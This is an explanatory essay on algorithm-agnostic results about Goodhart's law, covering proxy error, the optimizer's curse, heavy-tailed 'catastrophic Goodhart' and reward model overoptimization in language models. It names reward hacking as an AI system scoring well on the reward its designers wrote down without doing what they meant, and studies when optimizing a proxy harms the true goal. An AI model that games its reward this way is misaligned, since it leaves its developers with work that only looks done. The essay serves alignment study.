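# Results on Goodhart's law and reward hacking that do not depend on the learning algorithm

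## Proxies, optimizers and what it means to leave the learning algorithm out

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people use it as a target. For years, school league tables in England ranked secondary schools by how many pupils got a grade C or better in their exams, which is a reasonable rough guide to good teaching. But moving a pupil from a D to a C raised the count, while moving one from an F to an E or from a B to an A did not, so schools focused on pupils on the border between C and D. The count can rise this way even if most pupils learn no more than before.

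In a 1975 talk on monetary targets at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, the British economist Charles Goodhart suggested that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he described this as a throwaway remark. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on Keith Hoskin's work on accountability.

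Machine learning researchers often call the same failure reward hacking, meaning that a system scores well on the reward its designers wrote down without doing what they meant. Much of the evidence for it comes from particular systems and training methods, and may no longer apply when laboratories switch to another algorithm. A theorem that makes no assumptions about the learning algorithm avoids this problem. It applies wherever its other premises hold, whether the optimizer is natural selection, a government ministry or a training method that nobody has invented yet.

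Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort earlier formal work into three groups: work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards; work on supervised learning, in which it learns from labelled examples; and work they call paradigm-agnostic. A theorem without assumptions about learning needs other assumptions, such as how the measure and the goal vary together, which options are available, and how strongly the measure is optimized. Whether the theorem applies to a given system depends mostly on these assumptions.

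### Terms and notation

The true goal, G, is what the designer wants more of, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy, M, is the measure, objective or reward that someone optimizes in its place. (Some papers write V for the goal and U for the proxy.) The error, ξ, is the difference between them, so M = G + ξ. For example, if G is the percentage of the syllabus a pupil has mastered and M is their exam mark out of 100, a pupil who has mastered 60% and scores 68 has an error of 8. Luck with the questions, coaching in exam technique and a generous examiner all contribute to this error. The definition doesn't require ξ to be small, random or independent of G, so any theorem that needs one of these properties must include it as a premise.

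An optimizer is any process that makes high values of M more likely, however it works. A head teacher with a spreadsheet is one, and so is gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment engineers use to train neural networks.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly with some randomness. For example, a teacher might drill the class on past exam papers in one lesson out of four and work through the syllabus in the rest. If the teacher followed this policy before the league tables arrived, it is also the base policy, from which we measure any later change. For a language model, the base policy is the model before its developers began to optimize it against the reward in question. It assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt.

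KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new policy π and a base policy π₀ in a single situation, it is

D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · log₂ [ π(a) / π₀(a) ],

where the sum runs over the actions a. In words: for each action, take the factor by which its probability has changed, take the logarithm of that factor, and average the results, with the new probabilities as weights. If the league tables push the teacher from drilling in a quarter of lessons to drilling in three quarters, the divergence is 0.75 · log₂ 3 + 0.25 · log₂ (1/3), or about 0.79 bits. If the teacher now drills in every lesson, it is log₂ 4, which is 2 bits. And if the base policy had never included drilling at all, any amount of it would make the divergence infinite. So a finite limit on KL divergence lets an optimizer change how often things happen, but never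 lets it do something the base policy would never do. Machine-learning papers often use natural logarithms, in which case the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

### Three stand-ins for an optimizer

A theorem that leaves out the learning algorithm must still represent the optimizer somehow. The simplest choice is an exact maximizer, or argmax, which picks the option with the highest M from any set of options. How it finds that option does not matter, because every method that finds the maximum gives the same result, ties aside. This is a strong idealization. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, divide the shortfall of a real trained model into three parts. Approximation error arises because the model cannot represent the best solution, estimation error because the training data are a finite sample of the world, and optimization error because training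 stops before it finds the best model available. They argue that none of the three is ever zero in practice. If they are right, no trained system exactly maximizes the objective its developers specified, and a theorem about exact maximizers describes a limit that training can at best approach.

Another choice is to take a limit. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe a regulator who cannot see G and so admits only states of the world in which M reaches some threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi raise the threshold, m, towards the top of M's range and examine how the average of G changes among the cases with M > m. Conditioning on M > m discards every case at or below the threshold and keeps the rest in their original proportions.

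Majka and El-Mhamdi describe this way of modelling optimization as agnostic about mechanism. That is true of the learning process, but the model assumes that the optimizer reaches a high M by the same mix of routes as the baseline cases that reach it by luck. If one in a hundred schools with a pass rate above 95 per cent got there by altering exam scripts, conditioning on such a pass rate gives a one-in-a-hundred chance of altered scripts. A head teacher who looks for the easiest way past 95 per cent may be far more likely to alter them.

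Exact maximizers and limits both describe extreme optimization pressure. Results about moderate pressure usually give the optimizer a budget. In best-of-N sampling, the budget is the number of options, N, drawn from the base policy, and the optimizer keeps the one with the highest M. With a KL budget, the optimizer can choose any policy whose KL divergence from the base policy stays under a cap. A parameter can also control the pressure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers both an agent that maximizes the proxy outright and a softened version with a parameter λ for optimization pressure, where lowering λ tightens the constraint on the agent.

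### How hard an optimizer pushes

A proxy that works well under mild optimization pressure may still fail under strong pressure. For example, food that looks good is usually good, but *Why Agent Foundations?* points out that when cooks work very hard on a dish's appearance, they produce food for Instagram that is elaborately arranged, awkward to eat and rather ordinary in taste. Comparing amounts of optimization pressure requires a way to measure it.

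Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a measure of optimization in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). To compute it, we rank all possible outcomes by the optimizer's preferences and find the share that rank at least as high as the outcome it reached. Optimization power, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of that share, so a smaller share means more power. If there are 1,000 ways to run a school, and only eight of them, including the chosen one, yield at least as many C grades as the chosen one, the share is 8/1,000 and the power is log₂ 125, or about 7 bits. A share of one in a million gives 19.9 bits. When the optimizer works on a proxy M, we rank outcomes by M, so a school can exert 7 bits on its exam results without improving learning.

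The number does not describe how the search was done. A commenter under the post objected that a simple climber on a landscape with a single hill would get the same score as a much cleverer search that finds the highest of many peaks. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only to measure the size of the target, since one kind of search may stall where another succeeds at once. Leaving out the search method arguably makes the measure a worse gauge of intelligence, but it is right for theorems that are supposed to hold for any method.

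A more damaging objection, raised in the 2012 post *How to measure optimisation power*, is that "a million random tries" is not a rigorous notion. The answer depends on the distribution one draws from. A grammatical English sentence is extremely unlikely as a string of random letters but ordinary as the output of a language model. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review, addresses this by making the baseline explicit, as a default distribution over what would happen if one did not act or took some default action. A base policy can serve as this baseline. Even so, the scale is more useful for reasoning than for measurement, and Yudkowsky himself expected that nobody would be able to compute the figure for most real problems.

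With the baseline fixed, the different stand-ins for an optimizer can be measured on one scale, in bits. If a share p of baseline outcomes clears the threshold m, conditioning on M > m makes each surviving outcome 1/p times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the baseline is exactly log₂(1/p) bits. An outcome that only just clears the threshold has the same optimization power. The best of N independent draws lies, on average, in the top 1/(N + 1) of the baseline, so best-of-1,000 exerts roughly ten bits. An exact maximizer choosing among a million equally likely options with a single best one exerts 19.9 bits. If there are always rarer options that score higher, the number of bits grows without limit as m increases.

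### Four mechanisms under one name

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four ways for a proxy to fail. He and David Manheim developed the list into a paper in 2018. The basketball examples here are from *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of that paper.

- Regressional: choosing by M also chooses for the error, so an option with a very high M will tend to have a lower G than its M suggests, just as a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who stands 6'3".
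- Extremal: cases with an extreme M may differ in kind from the ordinary cases in which M and G went together, as with Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", who needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: acting on M by a route that does not pass through G leaves G where it was, which is the mistake of someone who takes up basketball in order to grow taller.
- Adversarial: other agents, with goals of their own, learn which proxy is in use and see to it that high values of M serve them, as when hopeful players lie about their height.

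Regressional and extremal failures require only selection, which means choosing among existing options without changing them. Causal failure requires intervention, which means acting on the world in a way that changes the measured quantity. Adversarial failure can arise through either.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an unsigned critique, disputes that these four kinds belong together and would drop the regressional one. Suppose that height and skill are imperfectly correlated, but that taller players are better on average across the whole range of heights. Someone who picks by height will miss the best player, but height is no worse a guide to skill than it was before. The critique would reserve Goodhart's name for losses beyond those that come from choosing by an imperfect measurement. It also finds the adversarial category too broad, and notes that this category is defined in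 terms of agents while the others are statistical. In a reply below the post, Manheim conceded that the adversarial kind was the least clear of the four. He wrote that his later work treats all failures among several agents as single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

Other writers use different categories. A commenter under *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law* distinguishes the problem of people gaming a measure they know about from that of a measure drifting away from what its users want. Mateusz proposes an alternative classification of the causes in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*.

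The critique of the regressional kind seems right about Strathern's wording, but this matters less to a designer, who benefits from knowing about a predictable shortfall whatever it is called. Part of the disagreement is about what has to fail. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the correlation only as a first check, then look at the average of G itself as the threshold rises, because the correlation can break down while the average of G stays high. For example, marks may carry almost no information about who knows more among the very highest scorers in an exam, even though that group as a whole still knows far more than everyone else. The measure has failed in this case, but selecting on it still serves the goal. In other cases the average of G levels off short of its maximum however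 high M gets, and in the worst cases it falls towards its lowest possible value.

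## Choosing the best-looking option when the measure is noisy

Suppose a scholarship board gives its one award to the pupil with the best exam mark among 1,000 applicants. The winner probably knows the subject well but probably also had some luck, such as questions that suited them, because knowledge and luck both raise marks. This is regressional Goodhart, with luck as the error ξ. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most fundamental of their four kinds and argue that it is unavoidable, because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal among the highest scores.

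### How much of a high score is error

We can quantify this by assuming that G and ξ are independent and that each has a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero. A pupil with G = 0 then knows an average amount, and a mark of 0 is average.

We want the average G among pupils with a given mark m. Split G into two parts, kM and a remainder G − kM, and choose the number k so that the remainder is uncorrelated with M. The covariance of G with M is Var(G), since an independent error contributes nothing to it. The covariance of kM with M is k·(Var(G) + Var(ξ)). The two are equal when k = Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(ξ)). When jointly Gaussian quantities are uncorrelated they are also independent, so knowing M tells us nothing about the remainder, which still averages zero. Therefore

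E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

The rest of the mark, (1 − k)·m, is the expected error. If G and ξ have equal variances, k is one half, so pupils with a mark of 4 have an average G of 2 and an average error of 2.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove a version of this formula for reward models, learned scorers that stand in for human judgement when developers train a language model. The formula also holds approximately for non-Gaussian errors, provided G is Gaussian and the errors stay within a narrow range. They interpret it to mean that optimization is divided between the goal and the noise in proportion to their variances.

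Since k is positive, a higher M always means a higher expected G under these assumptions. If this noise were the proxy's only fault, more optimization would never lower expected G. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, G rose and then fell, so they concluded that either the noise violated the assumptions or another kind of Goodhart failure was present.

### The best of a thousand and the best of a million

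Let G and ξ each have variance 1. To find what the board can expect from its winner, we need the average size of the largest of n Gaussian draws. This has no exact formula, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which compares ways of computing it. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ for n up to 100 million. For n = 1,000 this is 3.24 standard deviations. The standard deviation of M is √2 ≈ 1.41, so the best mark averages 4.58, and on average half of that is G.

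| Number of options | M of the top-ranked option | G of that option | Highest G among all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

These figures are averages, and the result of a single contest can be quite different. Grossmann calculates that the largest of 1,000 standard Gaussian draws lies between 2.68 and 4.05 in 95 per cent of cases, which puts the best mark between about 3.8 and 5.7.

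Going from a thousand applicants to a million roughly doubles the optimization power, from 10 bits to 20, and raises both the winner's G and the overestimate by about 1.1. The gap between the winner's G and the highest G among the applicants, which the board would get if it could rank them by G, also grows, from 0.9 to 1.4. The winner still has about 71 per cent of the highest G available, whatever the size of the field. As the field grows, the chance that the winner is the most knowledgeable applicant falls towards zero unless the correlation is perfect, even though the winner's G tends to keep rising.

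### The optimizer's curse

The argument so far has relied on Gaussian distributions. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that part of the conclusion holds without them. A decision maker has several options, each with a fixed true value G and an estimate M. The estimates might come from a $50,000 consulting study because working out the true values would cost millions. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero whatever the option's true value. Even so, someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to be lower than that estimate.

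Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

M(c) − G(c) ≥ M(c) − G(b) ≥ M(b) − G(b).

The first inequality holds because b is at least as good as c, and the second because c has at least as high an estimate as b. The right-hand side averages zero, since the estimate for b is unbiased. So the disappointment, on the left-hand side, averages zero or more. The errors don't have to be Gaussian, equal in size or independent of one another.

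If three options have the same true value and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. With ten options it is 1.54 too high. The best score is inflated in the same way when a laboratory tests ten equally good models and reports only that score. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) breaks this inflation down by observation. Each new observation adds to the expected best score when the leading models are close, and adds almost nothing once one model is far ahead.

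Differences between the true values reduce the disappointment, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their example has three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ. The original paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22 for Δ = 1, but its simulation contained an error, and *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure to 0.54. The average disappointment is 0.21 for Δ = 2 and 0.07 for Δ = 3.

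A decision maker can be disappointed without having chosen badly. When all three options are equally good, disappointment is greatest, but the decision maker loses nothing, because any other choice would have turned out just as well. At Δ = 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. Each wrong choice is worth at least 1 less than the best option, so the average loss is at least 0.27.

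### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the decision maker writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values, and a distribution for the errors. The decision maker then uses Bayes' rule to turn each estimate into a posterior mean, the average true value given everything observed, and ranks the options by these means. In the Gaussian case with a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean is k·M, so every estimate shrinks towards zero. The scholarship winner's estimate falls from 4.6 to 2.3, which is the true value the board will get on average.

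This removes the curse because the posterior mean already accounts for all the information used in the choice. The board picks a winner knowing the marks but not the true values. Given any set of marks, a pupil's average G equals that pupil's posterior mean, and picking the pupil because of those marks doesn't change that average.

The guarantee depends on having the right prior, and Ben-Haim asks where that prior is supposed to come from. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that a wrong prior brings the bias back. Suppose the board thinks G has a variance of 1 among the applicants, but the true variance is 0.25. The highest of 1,000 marks will average 3.6. The board halves this and expects a G of 1.8, but it should have multiplied by one fifth, and the winner's G averages 0.7.

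The board can detect this mistake from the marks. If it knows that the error variance is 1, perhaps because some pupils sat two papers, it can subtract that from the variance of all the marks to estimate the variance of G. Here the marks would have a variance of 1.25, whereas the board's prior implied 2. Hierarchical Bayesian models use this idea of estimating the prior from the whole set of options, and Smith and Winkler used one. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, recalls that a paper he published a year after theirs had much the same analysis.

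Technology companies can use such models to correct their estimates of how much product changes help. They test many changes, launch the ones with good results, and then often use the same measurements to report the gains, which tends to overstate them. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) finds that the overstatement grows with the noise in the experiments and with the threshold for launching. Its method lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments.

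A second, independent measurement also gives an unbiased forecast, and requires no prior. If the scholarship winner takes another exam of the same kind, the new mark will average 2.3, because luck in that exam played no part in the board's choice. Retesting only the winner corrects the forecast but doesn't help the board choose.

### When the highest score is the wrong choice

If every option has the same prior and the same error variance, shrinkage multiplies every estimate by the same k, so the order stays the same. The top-ranked option is still the best pick on the available evidence, but the board will be disappointed if it expects that option to be as good as its mark.

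This changes when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose one pupil has a mark of 4 from a single paper with an error variance of 3, and another has an average mark of 3 over twelve such papers. If the errors in the papers are independent, averaging cuts the error variance to 3/12, or 0.25. With a standard Gaussian prior for G, the expected values are

- for the single paper, 4 · 1/(1 + 3) = 1.0;
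- for the twelve papers, 3 · 1/(1 + 0.25) = 2.4.

A board that ranks by raw marks picks the first pupil and loses 1.4 in expected G. Correcting the estimates would have led the board to pick a different pupil, as well as changing its forecast.

Ben-Haim's alternative uses no priors. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option whose estimate could be off by the most, relative to its uncertainty, with the true value still meeting that minimum. If the board requires a G of 2, the twelve-paper pupil has a margin of two standard errors and the single-paper pupil has a margin of about 1.2. If it requires 3.5, only the single-paper pupil has any margin. The choice switches at a requirement of about 2.6, so the board has to justify its minimum instead of a prior.

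Unequal errors can also make stronger selection harmful. Suppose nine in ten applicants submit their average mark over twelve papers, one in ten submit the mark from a single paper, and the board sees only the marks. The average G is about 1.7 among applicants with a mark near 3, but about 1.3 among those with a mark near 4.5, because nearly all marks that high come from single papers. As marks rise further, the average G eventually rises again. So average G can fall as M rises over some range, even though the error is independent of G and no distribution has a heavy tail, which is the condition behind a more lasting kind of failure.

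Something similar may happen when developers select among a language model's answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, assume that a reward model is accurate on typical answers and unreliable on unusual ones. They used best-of-N sampling with a reward model as the proxy, drawing up to 512 answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent, then fell to 71.5 per cent at 512 samples. When they subtracted a penalty for how unusual an answer was, accuracy at 512 samples was 81.1 per cent. The penalty alone achieved 80.3 per cent, so most of the improvement seems to have come from avoiding unusual answers. We can't tell from the experiment whether the reward model's errors on those answers were only larger or also biased upwards.

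### What the optimizer has to do

Even slight selection produces the regressional effect. Suppose the scholarship board only discards the lower half of the marks and picks the winner at random from the rest, which is one bit of optimization. With unit variances, the remaining pupils have an average mark of 1.13, of which 0.56 is G and 0.56 is error. The filtering has raised the average G, but the remaining marks now overstate G on average.

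If the errors are unbiased and independent across options, the winner's error averages zero or more under any selection rule where raising one option's M, with the others unchanged, never makes that option less likely to win. This is because a higher error can only increase an option's chance of winning. The average is above zero if an option's error ever affects its chance of winning. The rule doesn't have to pick the maximum or apply a sharp threshold. For example, a lottery with extra tickets for higher marks satisfies the condition, as does a breeder who keeps the heavier animals. For an optimizer that always takes the highest M, Ben-Haim's proof doesn't require the errors to be independent.

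## Selecting ever more extreme values when errors have heavy tails

In extremal Goodhart, cases with an extreme M differ in kind from ordinary ones. Garrabrant's model of this uses only random sampling and a boundary. G and M are correlated Gaussian quantities, except that no case can exist with G² + M² above some limit. The procedure is to draw k points at random from the cases that can exist and keep the one with the highest M.

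For example, suppose both quantities have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8 and the limit is 16, so every possible point lies in a disc of radius 4. The boundary rules out only about three in a thousand of the points that the Gaussian distribution would otherwise produce, so a study of a few hundred ordinary cases would probably miss it. The chosen point then has roughly these values on average:

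| Points drawn | M of the top point | G of that point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 billion | above 3.9 | below 0.9 |

At first, more draws raise both M and G, because the correlation still holds among the points they reach. Near the edge of the disc, a higher M narrows the range of possible G. As k grows without limit, the chosen point approaches M = 4 and G = 0, which is the same G that a single random draw gives on average.

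If the error has a heavy tail, this rise and fall can also happen without a hard boundary, when G and ξ are independent and every combination of their values is possible.

### The conditioning theorem

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a two-part theorem about what happens to the average of G among cases where the proxy exceeds a threshold m, as m increases. They assume that G and ξ are independent and that G has a finite mean.

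The average E[G | M > m] grows without limit if

- G has no upper bound, and
- P(ξ > t + 1) / P(ξ > t) tends to 0 as t grows.

The average returns to E[G], its value with no selection at all, if

- ξ is subexponential, meaning that P(ξ₁ + ξ₂ > t) / P(ξ > t) tends to 2 for two independent errors ξ₁ and ξ₂, and
- tᵖ · P(G > t) / P(ξ > t) tends to 0 for some p greater than 1.

When two subexponential errors have a very large sum, it is nearly always because one of them is huge. The factor of 2 appears because it could be either one. Being subexponential is a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail, but the common heavy-tailed distributions satisfy it, including power laws and the lognormal. Kwa and colleagues call the return to baseline "catastrophic Goodhart", and they prove a separate theorem on KL penalties in which heavy tails have a similar effect.

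If two cases differ by one point of G, the one with the lower G needs an error larger by 1 to clear the threshold. When errors are standard Gaussian, an error above 3 is about 43 times as likely as one above 4, and an error above 5 is about 290 times as likely as one above 6. Raising the threshold therefore favours a high G more strongly. If P(ξ > t) is instead proportional to t⁻³, an error above 10 is only 1.33 times as likely as one above 11. An error above 100 is only 1.03 times as likely as one above 101, so a high enough threshold hardly favours a high G.

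The proof for light tails starts with an arbitrary level c. A case with G below c clears the threshold only if its error exceeds m − c, while a case with G above c + 1 clears it whenever its error exceeds m − c − 1. The condition on ξ makes the ratio of the first probability to the second tend to 0 as m grows, so selected cases with G below c become vanishingly rare compared with those above c + 1. The few below c can't lower the overall average much, because selection never lowers the average G within that group. So the average G of the selected cases eventually exceeds c, whatever c is.

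For heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues split the range of G into four parts, using a margin h that grows slowly with m.

- Cases with G below −h were rare to begin with, and selection makes them rarer.
- Cases with G between −h and h all have nearly the same chance of clearing the threshold, because the tail of ξ is almost flat over that range. Selection leaves their proportions as they were.
- Cases with G between h and m − h need a fairly large G and a fairly large error together, which is much less likely than a single huge error.
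- Cases with G above m − h hardly need any error, but the tail of G is too light for them to matter.

As h grows, the range from −h to h eventually includes almost the whole baseline distribution, so the selected samples have the same average G as the baseline.

### Three errors of the same average size

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works through particular pairs of goal and error distributions, including a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the error on this goal follows a power law, with P(ξ > x) = (0.1/x)^2.5 for x above 0.1. The average error is 1/6, and M has a correlation of 0.89 with G, so M looks like a good proxy. The table gives the average of G above each threshold for this error, for an exponential error with the same mean, and for a Gaussian error with the same mean and standard deviation as the power law.

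| Threshold on M | Power-law error | Exponential error | Gaussian error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 11 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

With the power-law error, a threshold of 1.05 keeps about one case in nine, and the average of G is near its peak. A threshold of 2 keeps one case in 730 (9.5 bits of selection) and loses about two thirds of the gain.

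With exponential error, the average of G stops changing once m passes 1. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so above that point an extra tenth of a point of G multiplies the probability of clearing the threshold by the same factor however high the threshold is. The average can also level off when G has no upper limit. If G is standard Gaussian and the error is exponential with mean 1/2, it approaches 2. An exponential tail is light by the usual definition, but not light enough for the theorem, which requires the ratio P(ξ > t + 1) / P(ξ > t) to fall to zero as t grows.

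El-Mhamdi and Hoang also track the correlation between G and M among the survivors. With a power-law error and a bounded goal, this correlation turns negative before it fades to zero. This happens because a power-law error that exceeds some level does so, on average, by an amount proportional to that level. In the example above, the average excess is two thirds of the level. At a threshold of 3, a case with G = 0 needs an error of 3 to survive, and the survivors with G = 0 have an average M of 5. A case with G = 1 needs an error of 2, and the survivors with G = 1 have an average M of 4.3. The highest values of M among the survivors therefore tend to go with lower values of G.

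They suggest a rule of thumb based on results like these. If the correlation between M and G is ρ, keeping less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the cases can be counterproductive. With ρ = 0.9 this means stopping at about the top half, and keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule seems too cautious for the power-law example, where the correlation is 0.89 but the average G keeps improving until only about a ninth of the cases remain.

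### How much heavier the error's tail must be

The theorem's condition for selection to fail includes the factor tᵖ, so it requires more than an error with a heavier tail than the goal. Suppose P(G > t) = t⁻³ and P(ξ > t) = t⁻²·⁵, both for t above 1, so the error's tail is slightly heavier. At a threshold of m = 10,000, about one survivor in a hundred is there because of a huge G. These few have an average G of about 15,000, which raises the average of the whole group to about 150, from a baseline of 1.5. The average keeps growing, roughly as the square root of m, even though a typical survivor has an ordinary G. For the average to return to its baseline, the error's tail has to be heavier by more than a factor of t.

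If the goal G has the heavier tail instead, M measures it very well at the extreme. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if both tails are also power laws, the correlation between G and M among the selected cases tends to 1 as selection becomes more extreme.

The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't specify how much selection a designer can safely use. Kwa and colleagues simulated selection by drawing up to 65,536 options and keeping the one with the highest M, with G usually varying twice as much as the error. With Gaussian errors, the G of the chosen option rose throughout. With lognormal errors and two kinds of Student's t errors, all heavy-tailed, it rose and then fell. In five of the six cases with these heavy-tailed errors, the fall began between a hundred and a thousand options, and in the sixth it began much later. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its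 mean is infinite, selection never raised G significantly.

A small error can postpone the failure much further. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the goal and the error both follow power laws, the error's tail is much heavier, and the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's. The damage begins only at about 22 bits of selection, when one case in four million remains.

### Four grades of failure

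The theorem assumes that G and ξ are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption and sort the possible outcomes into four grades by what happens as m approaches the top of M's range.

- No Goodhart: beyond some threshold, the correlation between G and M among the survivors stays positive, and the average of G approaches the top of its range.
- Benign: the correlation tends to zero, but the average of G still approaches the top of its range.
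- Weak: the average of G stays below some level short of the top.
- Strong: the average of G falls to the bottom of its range.

The exponential plateau and the return to baseline are both weak on these definitions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead call the effect weak when the correlation among survivors is near zero and strong when it is negative, so the power-law example is strong in their paper. An outcome can also meet the definitions of both no Goodhart and benign Goodhart, which happens if the correlation stays positive while shrinking towards zero and the average of G approaches its maximum.

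This overlap occurs when G and ξ are jointly Gaussian. Write a for the variance of G, b for the variance of ξ and c for their covariance. For large m, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that

E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The numerator is the covariance of G with M, and the denominator is the variance of M. When c = 0, the fraction equals k from the independent case. For any c, the correlation among survivors falls to zero in proportion to 1/m. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign because G still grows without limit.

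The paper assumes that a is greater than b, which guarantees that a + c is positive, because a covariance can't exceed √(ab) in size and √(ab) is less than a when b is less than a. Without this assumption, a + c can be negative. For example, a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 is a possible combination because c² = 2.25 is less than ab = 4. The paper doesn't work through this case, but its formula gives an average G of −0.25m, which falls without limit as m rises. This is strong Goodhart, even though every distribution involved is Gaussian.

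So light tails alone don't protect the goal. But this failure is easy to detect, because when a + c is negative, G and M are negatively correlated even before selection. In the example, that correlation is −0.35.

### Good proxies that fail at the top

When the quantities aren't jointly Gaussian, a proxy can pass a check on its overall correlation and still fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which G is standard Gaussian and the error averages zero at every value of G. The error has a variance of 4 when G is between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise. M has a correlation of 0.52 with G. At a high threshold, almost all survivors come from the noisy middle group, and cases near the upper edge of that group have the best chance of getting through. The average of G therefore tends to 1, instead of growing without limit as it would with independent errors. (The paper gives the limit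 as 0, which appears to be a slip.)

Selection does worse when the error is concentrated among the weakest pupils. Suppose an exam measures every pupil's knowledge, G, exactly, except that pupils with G below −1 guess, which gives them an error with mean zero and variance 4. The error is light-tailed and unbiased at every level of G, and the correlation between mark and knowledge is 0.78. Direct calculation gives an average G of 1.5 among pupils with marks above 2, 0.5 among those above 3, and −1.0 among those above 4. About one pupil in 1,750 gets a mark above 4, which corresponds to about eleven bits of selection. Nearly all of these pupils are lucky guessers, so selecting this strongly picks a group that knows less than the average pupil.

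An examiner could detect this by comparing the variance of the errors at different levels of G, but even that check can fail when the errors have heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error with mean zero and the same variance at every value of G, but with a tail that becomes heavier as G becomes more negative. As the threshold rises, a growing share of the selected cases are those with the heaviest-tailed errors, and the average G of the selected cases falls without limit. They conclude that hard selection tends to favour the values of G with the heaviest-tailed errors, so the outcome is worst when those are the values the designer least wants.

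Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse another such pairing, which allows an exact rate. G has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so its lowest possible value is 0. The error always exceeds a minimum η, and for x above η

P(ξ > x | G) = exp(−G · ((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)).

In this formula b is a shape parameter and no longer a variance. When G is close to zero, the exponent is close to zero even for large x, so large errors are common. The probability that ξ exceeds x, averaged over G, is (η/x)^(b−1), a power law whose tail is lighter for larger b.

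We can see what selection does by multiplying the density of G, which is exp(−G), by the chance that the error exceeds m − G. For large m, the product is close to exp(−G · (m/η)^(b−1)). This is the shape of an exponential distribution with a very small mean, so

E[G | M > m] ≈ (η/m)^(b−1).

The average of G falls to zero, the bottom of its range, and the effect is strong.

With b = 4 and η = 1, M has a correlation of 0.65 with G before selection. Working out the averages directly, without the approximation, gives

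| Threshold on M | Share of cases kept | Average G |
|---|---|---|
| none | all | 1 |
| 5 | 1 in 36 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1 in 890 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.001 |

Up to about m = 10, enough cases clear the threshold because their G is high to keep the average up. The number of these cases falls exponentially as m rises, while the number with a near-zero G and a huge error falls only as a power of m. The average therefore collapses suddenly, and a test on the best few dozen of a thousand cases would show no sign of it.

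Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that a lighter-tailed error does more harm in this example. At m = 100 with η = 1, the average of G is about 0.0001 for b = 3 and 0.000001 for b = 4. This difference arises only because the same threshold takes more bits of selection when the tail is lighter. The share of cases above the threshold is also about (η/m)^(b−1), which is one in 10,000 for b = 3 and one in a million for b = 4. At equal shares, the difference disappears, since a small top fraction α has an average G of about α whatever b is.

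### What one would have to know about a real proxy

To apply the conditioning theorem to a real proxy, a designer would need to know how the error's tail compares with the goal's and whether the error's size or shape depends on G, but the designer usually sees only M.

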